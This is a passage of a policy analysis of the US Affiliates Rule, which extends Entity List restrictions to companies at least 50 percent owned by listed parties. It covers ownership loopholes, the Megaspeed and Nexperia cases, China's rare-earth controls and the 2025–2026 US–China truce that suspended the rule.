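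Many Chinese internet groups use contracts instead of shares, because China limits foreign ownership in their industries. The founders own the Chinese company that holds the operating licence. Contracts give a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, the Chinese company's profits, its shareholders' votes and an option on its shares. Accountants treat the Chinese company as a subsidiary of the holding company. But if BIS listed the holding company, the rule would probably not extend to the Chinese company, because the holding company owns none of its shares.

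State ownership is harder to interpret. A city government may own two server companies, only one of which BIS has listed. The rule does not extend the listing to the other, because it covers only companies owned by listed parties and the city is not listed. This may be the right result, since companies with the same state owner can be fierce competitors. But the city may also have founded the second company because BIS listed the first, and the shareholdings would look the same in either case.

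### The argument for a line at 50 percent

A 50 percent line makes sense if listed companies get goods mainly through companies they own, exporters can see who owns a customer, and a listed company loses more by giving up its majority stake than it gains from being able to buy again.

BIS's listings give some support to the first of these. Besides Huawei's 153 entries, BIS has individually listed the members of several other groups. A January 2025 BIS notice added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore. Eight of the 16 had names containing Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, or Sophon, its brand. But officials can find a company called Wuxi Sophgo far more easily than one that shares no name or shareholder with its real customer, so the list probably exaggerates how much of the trade goes through subsidiaries. The straw purchases in the Gong case and the resellers' sales to listed universities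 involved no known ownership tie.

BIS chose an ownership test partly because exporters can see ownership more easily than control. Kharon and WireScreen found thousands of majority-owned companies in open sources. Until September 2025, however, listed companies had little reason to hide their subsidiaries from American suppliers, because the subsidiaries could buy unrestricted goods anyway. If the rule takes effect permanently, some groups will presumably start to conceal their stakes, and data vendors will find fewer of these subsidiaries.

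The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, so it provides little evidence of what listed companies would give up to escape it. OFAC's older rule provides better evidence.

### Stakes reduced under OFAC's rule

In April 2018 OFAC blocked the Russian metals magnate Oleg Deripaska and several of his companies, including Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, and its parent En+. Deripaska owned about 70 percent of En+. Aluminium prices jumped, and European manufacturers worried about their supplies.

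OFAC lifted the sanctions on En+, Rusal and a related power company in January 2019, but kept Deripaska on its list. Deripaska had agreed to cut his stake in En+ to just under 45 percent. Under the agreement, OFAC also required that he vote no more than 35 percent of the shares, that independent trustees vote others, that independent directors form a majority of the board, and that the companies report regularly to OFAC.

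Many in Congress thought the agreement too weak. The New York Times, citing a confidential document, reported that Deripaska and his allies would together still own most of En+. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions, but a similar resolution in the Senate got only 57 of the 60 votes it needed.

OFAC, whose ownership test BIS copied, was thus unwilling to rely on ownership alone when a large company was at stake. It could insist on the other terms because it had blocked En+ and Rusal by name. If they had been blocked only under the 50 percent rule, a genuine sale to an unconnected buyer could have freed them without any agreement about votes or directors. However, OFAC advises caution with companies that a blocked person still controls.

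The case is also only limited evidence that giving up a majority is too expensive. Deripaska gave his up under much heavier pressure than BIS can apply, because OFAC's sanctions threatened the companies' access to banks, customers and metal exchanges. A subsidiary under the Affiliates Rule keeps its bank accounts and most of its value. A listed server maker that owns 60 percent of a subsidiary could sell 11 percent to a friendly city fund, collect the money and leave the same managers in place.

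Some owners sell their stakes even when the rule does not require it. Gennady Timchenko, another Russian billionaire, sold his stake of about 43 percent in the oil trader Gunvor to his business partner in March 2014, the day before OFAC blocked him. The sale may have reassured Gunvor's banks, but in November 2025 the Treasury publicly called the company "the Kremlin's puppet", which Gunvor denied.

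These sales made the news, so they are weak evidence of how common such sales are. There seems to be no published study of whether sanctioned owners' stakes cluster just below 50 percent. Counting 49 percent stakes would not be enough, because joint venture partners chose that figure long before OFAC had a 50 percent rule. Researchers would need to compare stakes before and after an owner's listing and find out who bought any shares the owner sold.

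### Megaspeed's owners, on paper and in practice

Megaspeed rents out computing power from Singapore. According to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), it was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and belonged to a Chinese video-game company. In March 2023, the game company sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, whose English name is Alice Huang, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. Huang became managing director, and 7Road International was renamed Megaspeed.

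In November 2023 Megaspeed's shares moved again, to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found in the official register that Swiftdata owns all 10 million Megaspeed shares. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both companies. At Swiftdata's registered address Liang found an interior design firm whose co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. There may be a mundane explanation, since the design firm and Swiftdata have the same company secretary, who could have used one client's address for another.

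The Chinese business magazine Caixin gives a very different account of who was in charge. Its investigation, archived in China Digital Times' *【404文库】财新｜康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026), draws on hundreds of documents from Megaspeed, its affiliates, customers and suppliers. People familiar with the company told the magazine that Tan, Swiftdata's sole shareholder, only signed papers, and that Kang Wei, a Chinese financier and longtime associate of Alice Huang, ran Megaspeed. Kang signed nothing, and none of the companies named him as a director or legal representative. Most of the operating staff were in China and had employment contracts with other companies he controlled. The only possible link to him in public filings was a director of the Indonesian subsidiary who shared his surname and was said to be his nephew.

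Caixin's informants are anonymous, and people who worked for a company under investigation have reasons to blame someone else. But their account would explain how a company with a single Singaporean director grew from $33 million in assets in 2023 to about $3 billion a year later.

Alice Huang's role is also unclear. According to the register, she left as managing director in November 2023. But *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* describes her as chief executive when US and Singaporean officials interviewed her in mid-2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, adds that, according to Singapore, she downplayed her role. A summary of CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls her the controlling shareholder, which contradicts the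 register unless someone holds the shares for her.

If Kang and Huang did use nominees, the arrangement backfired. Both have since lost control of Megaspeed, according to Caixin. Kang is in custody over another matter, and Huang lost a struggle over the company seals, which in China can be used to sign for a company. One person blamed her loss on her habit of controlling companies through people who held shares for her. Hiding an ownership stake is risky because the hidden owner may be unable to go to court if the nominee stops obeying. This risk supports the 50 percent line better than anything in the Deripaska case does, though a state-backed group would have other ways to discipline a nominee.

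### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Thairath Online reports that the imports included about 136,000 chips, over half of them Blackwells. An Nvidia spokesperson has since said that Nvidia is completing its checks on Aivres, which supplied some of the servers, and does not plan to sell to it.

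Megaspeed intended from the start to serve Chinese companies that could not import such chips. In the business plan Caixin describes, a Chinese cloud company would first settle the type, price and number of chips with Nvidia, then sign a lease with Megaspeed that guaranteed a minimum payment. Megaspeed would order the chips only after signing the lease, then install them in a data centre and run them for the customer.

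Megaspeed's main customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The total in the title is in Singapore dollars and equals US$13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), it includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so the same machine may well be counted more than once.

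One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit seems to have been large enough to pay for the machines outright. Apex is not listed in Megaspeed's share register, but it apparently supplied much of the money for hardware that Megaspeed bought on its behalf.

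Renting chips abroad was largely legal at the time. The records do not identify the end users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on December 1 that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would send them to China.

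Loan filings provide separate evidence of Blackwell chips inside China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), they show that a firm called Shanghai Shuoyao offered a rack of 72 of the chips, installed in a Shanghai data centre, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Caixin includes a group of companies named Shuoyao among those that Kang controlled and that employed Megaspeed's staff. The people and places are closely connected, but this doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Proof would require matching the rack's serial number to one of Megaspeed's purchases.

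### Why the Affiliates Rule would have missed Megaspeed

In November 2026, BIS listed Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies together with Megaspeed. Exporters now need a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to any of the seven, and licence applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

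The Affiliates Rule would almost certainly not have covered Megaspeed before the listing, even if BIS had never suspended the rule, because none of the known owners, from the game company to Swiftdata and Tan, was a listed party. If Caixin is right that Tan was only a signatory and the true owner was Kang or Alice Huang, neither of them was listed either, so even an exporter who knew everything Caixin later found would have had no listed shareholder to report. Treating Apex's deposits as a form of ownership would not have helped, since BIS had not listed Apex or Alibaba.

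A listed company could have secretly held a majority of Megaspeed. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, and US investigators spent more than a year examining Megaspeed's ownership. But a tie to China does not count as ownership by a listed company under the rule.

Now that BIS has listed Swiftdata, if the rule came back into force it would automatically cover any new foreign subsidiary of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. It would not cover a new company that Tan owned personally, or another subsidiary of Alibaba.

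### A lower threshold

BIS asked for comments in the Federal Register on a threshold below 50 percent, although it expected exporters to find a lower one harder to adopt than OFAC's 50 percent, which they already know.

With a 25 percent threshold, the rule would cover the cloud company whose 49 percent owner picks the board. It would also have covered Suma while Sugon still owned 30 percent of it. A listed parent would have to sell much more of a subsidiary to escape the rule. A parent that owned 60 percent would have to sell more than half of its stake to get below 25 percent, and might well lose control of the managers as a result.

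Lowering the threshold to 25 percent would also bring more harmless companies under the rule. Their number would grow faster than the change from 50 to 25 suggests, because coverage passes down the chain of ownership. Under the 50 percent rule, a listed company's economic interest in a restricted company three links down can be as low as 12.5 percent. With a 25 percent threshold, it can be about 1.6 percent. The lower threshold would also restrict a company in which two unconnected listed investors each held 13 percent.

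BIS could reduce this problem by applying the lower threshold only to stakes that listed parties hold directly. It could also set the threshold at a stake that carries some actual power. In Chinese companies, for example, major decisions such as mergers and changes to the articles need two-thirds of the votes, so a shareholder with more than a third can block them. That makes one-third easier to defend than 25 percent, though the power to block a merger does not by itself let a shareholder make the company order servers.

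No ownership threshold would have covered Megaspeed, because listed parties had no known stake in it. The same is probably true of Nettrix.

### The European tests of control

The European Union and the United Kingdom consider control as well as ownership when they freeze a sanctioned person's assets. Their rules, like OFAC's, cover money and property. Neither designed them for export blacklists, but BIS could borrow the idea.

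Under EU guidance, a sanctioned person owns a company by holding at least half of it. They control it if, for instance, they can appoint most of the board, have the right to use its assets, or can exercise a dominant influence over it through a contract. The UK's ownership threshold is more than half of the shares or votes, and the right to appoint most of the board also counts. The UK also treats a company as controlled if it is reasonable to expect that the sanctioned person could, if they chose, get its affairs run as they wish, by whatever means.

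Either test would cover a 49 percent owner that picks the board and a holding company that controls another company through contracts. Either would also cover an owner hidden behind a nominee, but only after someone found the nominee agreement.

But control tests would require much more judgement from exporters. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in London, in a case about a Russian state-owned bank, suggested that the UK test might make President Putin the controller of every company in Russia. The judges did not need to decide the point, and the government soon said that it made no such presumption. A High Court judge then read the test more narrowly, asking whether a sanctioned person already had influence over the company. For some weeks, though, British firms could reasonably have wondered whether they could deal with any Russian company. If BIS listed a Chinese ministry or official under a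 similar test, exporters would face the same question about Chinese state companies.

European officials do not always rely on the control test themselves. In March 2022, the Russian fertiliser and coal magnate Andrey Melnichenko withdrew as beneficiary of the trust that held his companies, and his wife took his place. The EU sanctioned him the next day. It could have argued that he still controlled the companies, but in June it sanctioned her too, which spared banks and suppliers from having to judge whether he did.

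Strict liability would make a control test harsher in the United States. An exporter can ask a customer for its share register and compare the percentages with a fixed threshold, but it cannot expect an honest answer if it asks whom the customer's managers obey. A fairer version would keep strict liability for recorded ownership but penalise exporters over control only if they knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out.

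### Naming the company

BIS can already restrict a company in which listed parties own little or nothing, because the Affiliates Rule did not change the End-User Review Committee's power to list individual companies. BIS used this power to restrict Nettrix and Megaspeed.

| | 49 percent owner that picks the board | Hidden majority owner behind a nominee | Control by contract | Two companies with the same unlisted state owner |
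|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent rule | Not covered | Covered, if anyone can prove it | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 25 percent rule | Covered | Covered, if anyone can prove it | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| EU or UK control test | Covered | Covered, if anyone can prove it | Covered | Covered only if the listed one controls the other |
| Individual listing | Covered once BIS names the company | Covered once BIS names the company | Covered once BIS names the company | Covered once BIS names the unlisted one |

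Individual listing has the widest reach and gives exporters the most certainty, because they only have to recognise a name. Its weakness is that someone in government has to act. In October 2025, about a year into the American inquiry into Megaspeed, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries". BIS listed the company 13 months later, after Congress had taken up the matter.

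The delay probably had other causes besides a lack of evidence. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for not acting while other departments were pressing for a listing. President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China. An ownership rule is harder to delay in this way because it applies to new subsidiaries automatically, although a president can suspend the whole rule.

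Even a listing by name can leave doubt about which goods it covers. BIS listed Megaspeed without the footnote that usually extends such entries to foreign-made products, so Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop sales of AI chips at all. BIS replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made, because its other rules already gave it authority over them.

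The best combination is probably a fixed ownership threshold for exporters and a control test for officials. BIS would use intelligence that exporters do not have to decide who controls a company, and publish the name. The committee's existing standard lets it do nearly all of this. It could also name individuals more often. The November listing covered seven companies and no people, so whoever really ran Megaspeed can run another company that is not on the list.

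## Six weeks in force, then suspension in the US–China truce

BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect on September 29, 2025, and suspended it on November 10. The best-known company it covered in those six weeks was Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips and has a blacklisted Chinese owner. A fight over who ran Nexperia left carmakers short of parts that autumn. China meanwhile issued sweeping export controls of its own, and in November the two governments suspended both sets of controls.

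### A Dutch company with a listed owner

Nexperia is headquartered in Nijmegen and has more than 12,500 employees. It ships over 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Carmakers use its transistors, diodes and logic chips in everything from lights to electronic control units. The industry calls such parts legacy chips, which come from older production processes, have little computing power and are no use for training AI.

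Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia in 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 over the risk that goods would reach China's military, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Under the legally distinct standard, suppliers could sell to Nexperia as before. The Affiliates Rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of it.

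BIS had not accused Nexperia of anything, but Nexperia's managers had seen the danger of Chinese ownership early. According to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, they asked the Dutch economics ministry in late 2023 to help the company win recognition as a Dutch chip company. The Dutch government had scrutinised Nexperia's purchase of Nowi, a start-up in Delft, before clearing it. The British government had blocked Nexperia's purchase of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, after the deal was done.

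On June 12, 2025, the US State Department's nonproliferation bureau told Dutch officials that it was "problematic" for Nexperia's chief executive still to be "the same Chinese owner", according to minutes that a court later quoted and that Dutch News reported in *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The bureau meant Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. It said Zhang would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia was to qualify for an exemption, according to further minutes reported by KION, a Californian news station. Washington also wanted more separation between Nexperia and Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis. Zhang declined to resign.

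The Americans' conditions concerned who ran Nexperia, which is strange for a rule that counts shares. Replacing Zhang would have left Wingtech's stake at 100 percent, so the rule would still have covered Nexperia. A new chief executive could only have helped Nexperia win an exclusion, by making diversion to Wingtech look less likely.

### The Dutch government steps in

On September 30 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year without the government's agreement. Its factories could keep operating normally. Karremans said he could stop harmful decisions but did not run the company, and that the many news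 reports saying the state had taken control of it were incorrect.

Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of October 14. He wrote that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned, which had no ties to Nexperia. In a second *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated November 19, Karremans added that there had been plans to close or drastically shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough had moved.

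The day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors took their own case to the Enterprise Chamber, the corporate-governance division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. On October 7 the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator while the case lasted.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Nexperia's shares still belong to its immediate shareholder, Yuching Holding, which has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. After October 7, Wingtech therefore still owned all of Nexperia but had almost no control over it. The Affiliates Rule presumably still covered the company. The rule misses the opposite case, in which a listed owner holds 49 percent of a company and picks its board. The Dutch government was meanwhile seeking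 an exemption for Nexperia, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

### How carmakers ran short of chips

Most of Nexperia's chips travel from Europe to Asia before they reach a carmaker. Factories in Germany and Britain make the wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. On October 4 the Chinese commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components and sub-assemblies.

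The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering but could not make up the difference. China had in effect put the Chinese plants' deliveries under a licence requirement. Karremans wrote that long waits and uncertainty about these licences had left Nexperia's customers short of chips and halted production at some of them. Honda stopped production at its car factory in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October. At about the same time, Nexperia's head office further held up supply by stopping wafer shipments to its Chinese plant, saying the local managers had not paid for them.

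Wingtech insisted that any deal to restart exports had to reinstate Zhang, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025). The eventual deal did not. On November 1, as part of their wider trade deal, the United States and China announced that Nexperia's exports from China would resume, and companies could apply to Chinese authorities for exceptions to the ban. On November 19, with some chips arriving again, Karremans suspended the order. Nexperia still had to inform the ministry if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

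Karremans faced criticism in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. A member of the pro-European party Volt accepted that the minister had needed to act, but compared his handling of the matter to a driver flooring the accelerator without updating the navigation. The member also asked whether Karremans had correctly judged beforehand how China might react.

### How far the rule was to blame

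The Affiliates Rule restricts what suppliers can send to a company but does not directly affect what the company can sell. It had also barely begun to restrict Nexperia's purchases. The temporary general licence still let exporters supply its European sites, and BIS suspended the whole rule before that licence ran out. Nexperia announced in mid-October that it had prepared sufficiently and was confident of a solution. Its Chinese plants were in a weaker position, because their owner was itself a covered company and the general licence probably did not help them. But there is no sign that a lack of American goods stopped these plants, and the shortage came from China's ban on their exports.

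China imposed that ban in response to the Dutch order. It is less clear whether the American rule led to the Dutch order. The timing looks suspicious, since BIS released the rule on a Monday and Karremans acted the next day. WorldECR's *Dutch minister seeks to resolve Nexperia dispute with China* (2025) quotes a television interview in which Karremans insisted that this "really was a coincidence". He had made a preliminary decision several days before learning of the American plans. The Americans had explained that they wanted to finish before a government shutdown. Karremans also told parliament that no other country had had a say in the order.

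Even if all of that is true, the rule would still bear some responsibility, because Nexperia had reason to expect something like it. KION reports that, according to the court papers, the Dutch economics ministry had told the company about a possible new American measure. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia. It saw indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". Nexperia had stopped honouring its agreements with the ministry, and Zhang had limited the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal.

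The court also found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, a finding with no obvious connection to American export rules. It has not yet decided whether anyone mismanaged the company. But if the investigators confirm those indications, the approaching rule helped cause the conduct that led the Dutch government to intervene, even if Karremans did not have the United States in mind when he chose the date.

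The Chinese part of Nexperia and the rest of the company were still in dispute a year after BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, which also suggests that the rule was not the main thing dividing them. Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia then sued Wingtech, Nexperia's own Chinese business and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

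The rule was probably one of several pressures on Zhang and at most a distant cause of the shortage. BIS could hardly have predicted the rest of the chain of events. Still, it had published an estimate of how many extra licence applications the rule would bring, but no estimate of how other governments might respond when a company they depended on suddenly came under American restrictions.

### China's own ownership test

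On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS released the Affiliates Rule, China's commerce ministry published new export controls on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. China had already required export licences for several of them since April 2025. The resulting disruption threatened factories in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026).

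The October controls went much further than the April ones because they covered trade between foreign countries. Under the ministry's Announcement No. 61, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made products if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A Japanese company could therefore need Beijing's permission to sell a magnet containing Chinese dysprosium to a customer in Texas. The requirement also applied to certain products that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

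The design resembles the EAR's own rules for foreign-made products, although the usual American threshold is 25 percent. China also copied the new American fifty-percent rule. The ministry would in principle refuse licences for sales to parties on its own export control list and watch list, and to subsidiaries in which those parties held 50 percent or more.

China's ownership test had a narrower effect than BIS's. It set out how officials should decide applications for rare-earth goods, which needed a licence anyway, while a listing that passes down to a subsidiary under the Affiliates Rule can create a licence requirement for ordinary goods such as a desk lamp. But the Chinese controls as a whole were much broader, because they applied to buyers everywhere, listed or not.

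The ministry probably had most of its licensing system ready before the United States announced the Affiliates Rule. Only ten days separated the two announcements, and eight of them fell in China's national holiday, which left very little time to design a system covering so many of the world's manufacturers. The American rule gave the ministry an occasion to publish the system and perhaps the idea for its 50 percent test. The ministry defended its measures a few days after announcing them, complaining that the United States had used an ownership rule to extend its controls to thousands of Chinese companies. KION's report also describes Beijing as angered by the American move.

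### The deal in Busan

President Trump responded on October 10 by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Negotiators from the two countries met in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. They agreed to a truce of about a year, starting on November 10. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule that day to fulfill an American promise, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025).

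| | What the United States suspended | What China suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Affiliates Rule | The October 2025 controls on rare earths and other materials, including the 50 percent test |
| Tariffs | An additional 24 percent on Chinese goods | An additional 24 percent on US goods |
| Shipping | Port fees on Chinese-linked ships | Port fees on US-linked ships |
| Named companies | Nothing | Measures against 11 US firms on one list and 16 on another |

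Beyond these suspensions, the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China promised to buy soybeans, crack down on chemicals used to make fentanyl, and let Nexperia's Chinese plants export again. It kept its April 2025 licence requirements but promised to make licences easier to get.

The United States did not suspend any entries on the Entity List, but on November 10 BIS removed one Chinese company, a subsidiary of the American electronics distributor Arrow. Caixin points out that six of Arrow's trade names had been listed under an unrelated Hong Kong firm with almost the same name, which stayed on the list. BIS had already let Arrow resume normal business, so the removal probably had little to do with the truce.

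### What the stay switched off

Legally, the suspension is a stay, which leaves a rule on the books but without effect for a set time. BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended every change the Affiliates Rule had made to the EAR, including the ownership test for all three kinds of listed party, Red Flag 29, and the extension of the foreign direct product rule to unlisted affiliates. The legally distinct standard applied again from November 10.

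BIS's notice removed the new provisions from the regulations through November 9, 2026, and provided for their return the next day, "indefinitely". They would come back without a vote, a new rule or evidence that evasion had got worse, unless BIS acted again to extend the suspension.

During the suspension, exporters still needed a licence to supply any party on the Entity List, and could not knowingly supply one through a subsidiary. The China-wide controls on advanced chips also remained in force. OFAC's 50 percent rule did too, because the truce did not cover financial sanctions.

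The suspension did not excuse sales made while the rule was in force. Suppose a distributor sent ordinary network switches to the Shanghai subsidiary of a listed server maker on October 20, 2025, without a licence. If no exception applied, the distributor broke the rule, and BIS can still penalise it. The same shipment on November 20 would have been lawful, provided the switches were for the subsidiary's own use. BIS does not seem to have publicly penalised anyone for a sale in those six weeks.

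### Two more months

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension of the truce on September 23, 2026, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xi was arriving in Washington for a state visit. Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but did not promise one by the new deadline. He said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the extension and that the two governments agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods.

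Exporters waited another six weeks for the legal text, which the Bureau of Industry and Security filed on November 5 and published on November 9, the last day of the original suspension. The bureau gave no reason for choosing two months. The exact end date is somewhat unclear because the summary extends the suspension "through" January 10, 2027, while the operative sentence uses "until" January 10. Under the first notice, the suspension ran until November 9 and the provisions returned on November 10. On the same reading, the rule would return on Monday, January 11.

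China published its terms the same day. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), it will keep the 24 percent tariff suspended for two more months and leave a 10 percent tariff in place. It extended its export-control waivers for certain critical minerals to January 10, along with the suspension of its port fees and of its measures against the 27 American firms. It also extended sanctions relief by two months for five US-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean.

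Suspending these Chinese measures can leave more restrictions in place than the American stay does. In April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. While the ban is suspended, exporters still need to apply for a licence to supply those organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and the commerce ministry decides each case. During the American stay, an American exporter needs no licence to supply an unlisted Chinese subsidiary unless another rule requires one.

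Trump and Xi met again in mid-November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They left tariffs as they were, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) adds that they reached no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the main question was what it would take to extend the ceasefire beyond January, and that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December. By early December neither government had announced what would happen after January 10.

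A dispute over tariffs could also end the truce. American courts have struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and the administration has said it will replace them under another law. China has warned that it may adjust its own tariffs in response.

### Whether the trade was worth it

Critics can fairly say that the United States bargained away a security measure. BIS had justified the Affiliates Rule by saying that listed parties could easily buy through subsidiaries, and that did not change in six weeks. In its two suspension notices, BIS did not argue that the danger had receded or mention China. In the first, it said it would spend the year evaluating the security interests at stake. In the second, it reported no findings, and it had still not considered the 29 public comments on the rule. Any government that wants an American control lifted could conclude that it should restrict supplies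 of something American factories depend on.

Defenders of the deal can answer that the United States gave up rather little. BIS had expected few licence applications, although its estimate did not count abandoned sales. On the available evidence, the rule would have missed Nettrix, Megaspeed and Aivres, three of the most important companies in the AI server trade. In return, China suspended controls that could have stopped production lines in several industries at once.

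The truce has not stopped the United States from changing its chip policy either. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule. The Treasury also leads the trade talks with China, so it evidently did not think the truce ruled out new controls.

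Whether the Affiliates Rule helped the United States in the talks depends on whether China would have published its October controls without it. If not, the United States gave up the rule to end the retaliation for it, and was back where it had been in September before the rule was issued. If China would have published them anyway, the rule was useful because the United States could trade it instead of something it valued more. The speed of the Chinese announcement suggests that China would have acted anyway. Even so, nobody outside the talks can tell how much of China's concession was in return for suspending the rule and how much was for the tariff cuts.

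The truce may also involve a US concession that appears in neither government's list. Trump's defence of the delay over Megaspeed suggests that officials are holding back individual listings to protect the truce. If so, the United States is forgoing its best remedy for companies that no ownership rule covers.

The deal seems defensible to me as a single exchange in November 2025. It gets harder to defend with each extension, because a listed group can sell 11 percent of a subsidiary in weeks, while American and European manufacturers using the time to find other sources of rare earths must wait years for a new mine or refinery.

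### Restructuring before the rule returns

Whether the Affiliates Rule applies depends on who owns a company when the goods are shipped. A parent that sells part of its stake the day before the rule returns is in the same position as one that sold a year earlier, so listed groups can use the date in BIS's notice to work out how long they can wait to sell.

Suppose a blacklisted server maker owns 60 percent of a subsidiary. Selling 11 percent to a friendly city fund, cutting its stake to 49 percent, would cost it $3 million in fees and a lower price for the shares. If the rule returned and the parent had not sold, the subsidiary would lose $10 million a year in profit. A parent that could sell only now or never, and looked only one year ahead, should sell if it thinks the rule has more than a 30 percent chance of returning, because 30 percent of $10 million is $3 million.

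But the parent can also wait to see whether the rule returns. If it does, and a sale takes three months, the parent would lose $2.5 million in profit on top of the $3 million cost of the sale. If the rule never returns, waiting costs nothing. On these figures, selling early makes sense only if the chance of a return is above about 55 percent. The parent could do better still by drafting a contract now that completes the sale only if BIS lets the rule return. It would then lose almost no profit.

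Each extension presumably makes the rule's return look less likely and so weakens the incentive to sell shares early. That helps the rule, because fewer groups will have rearranged their shares by the time it comes back. But the groups that have prepared can still escape it at short notice. A permanent rule that took effect without warning would have covered their subsidiaries until the sales were complete.

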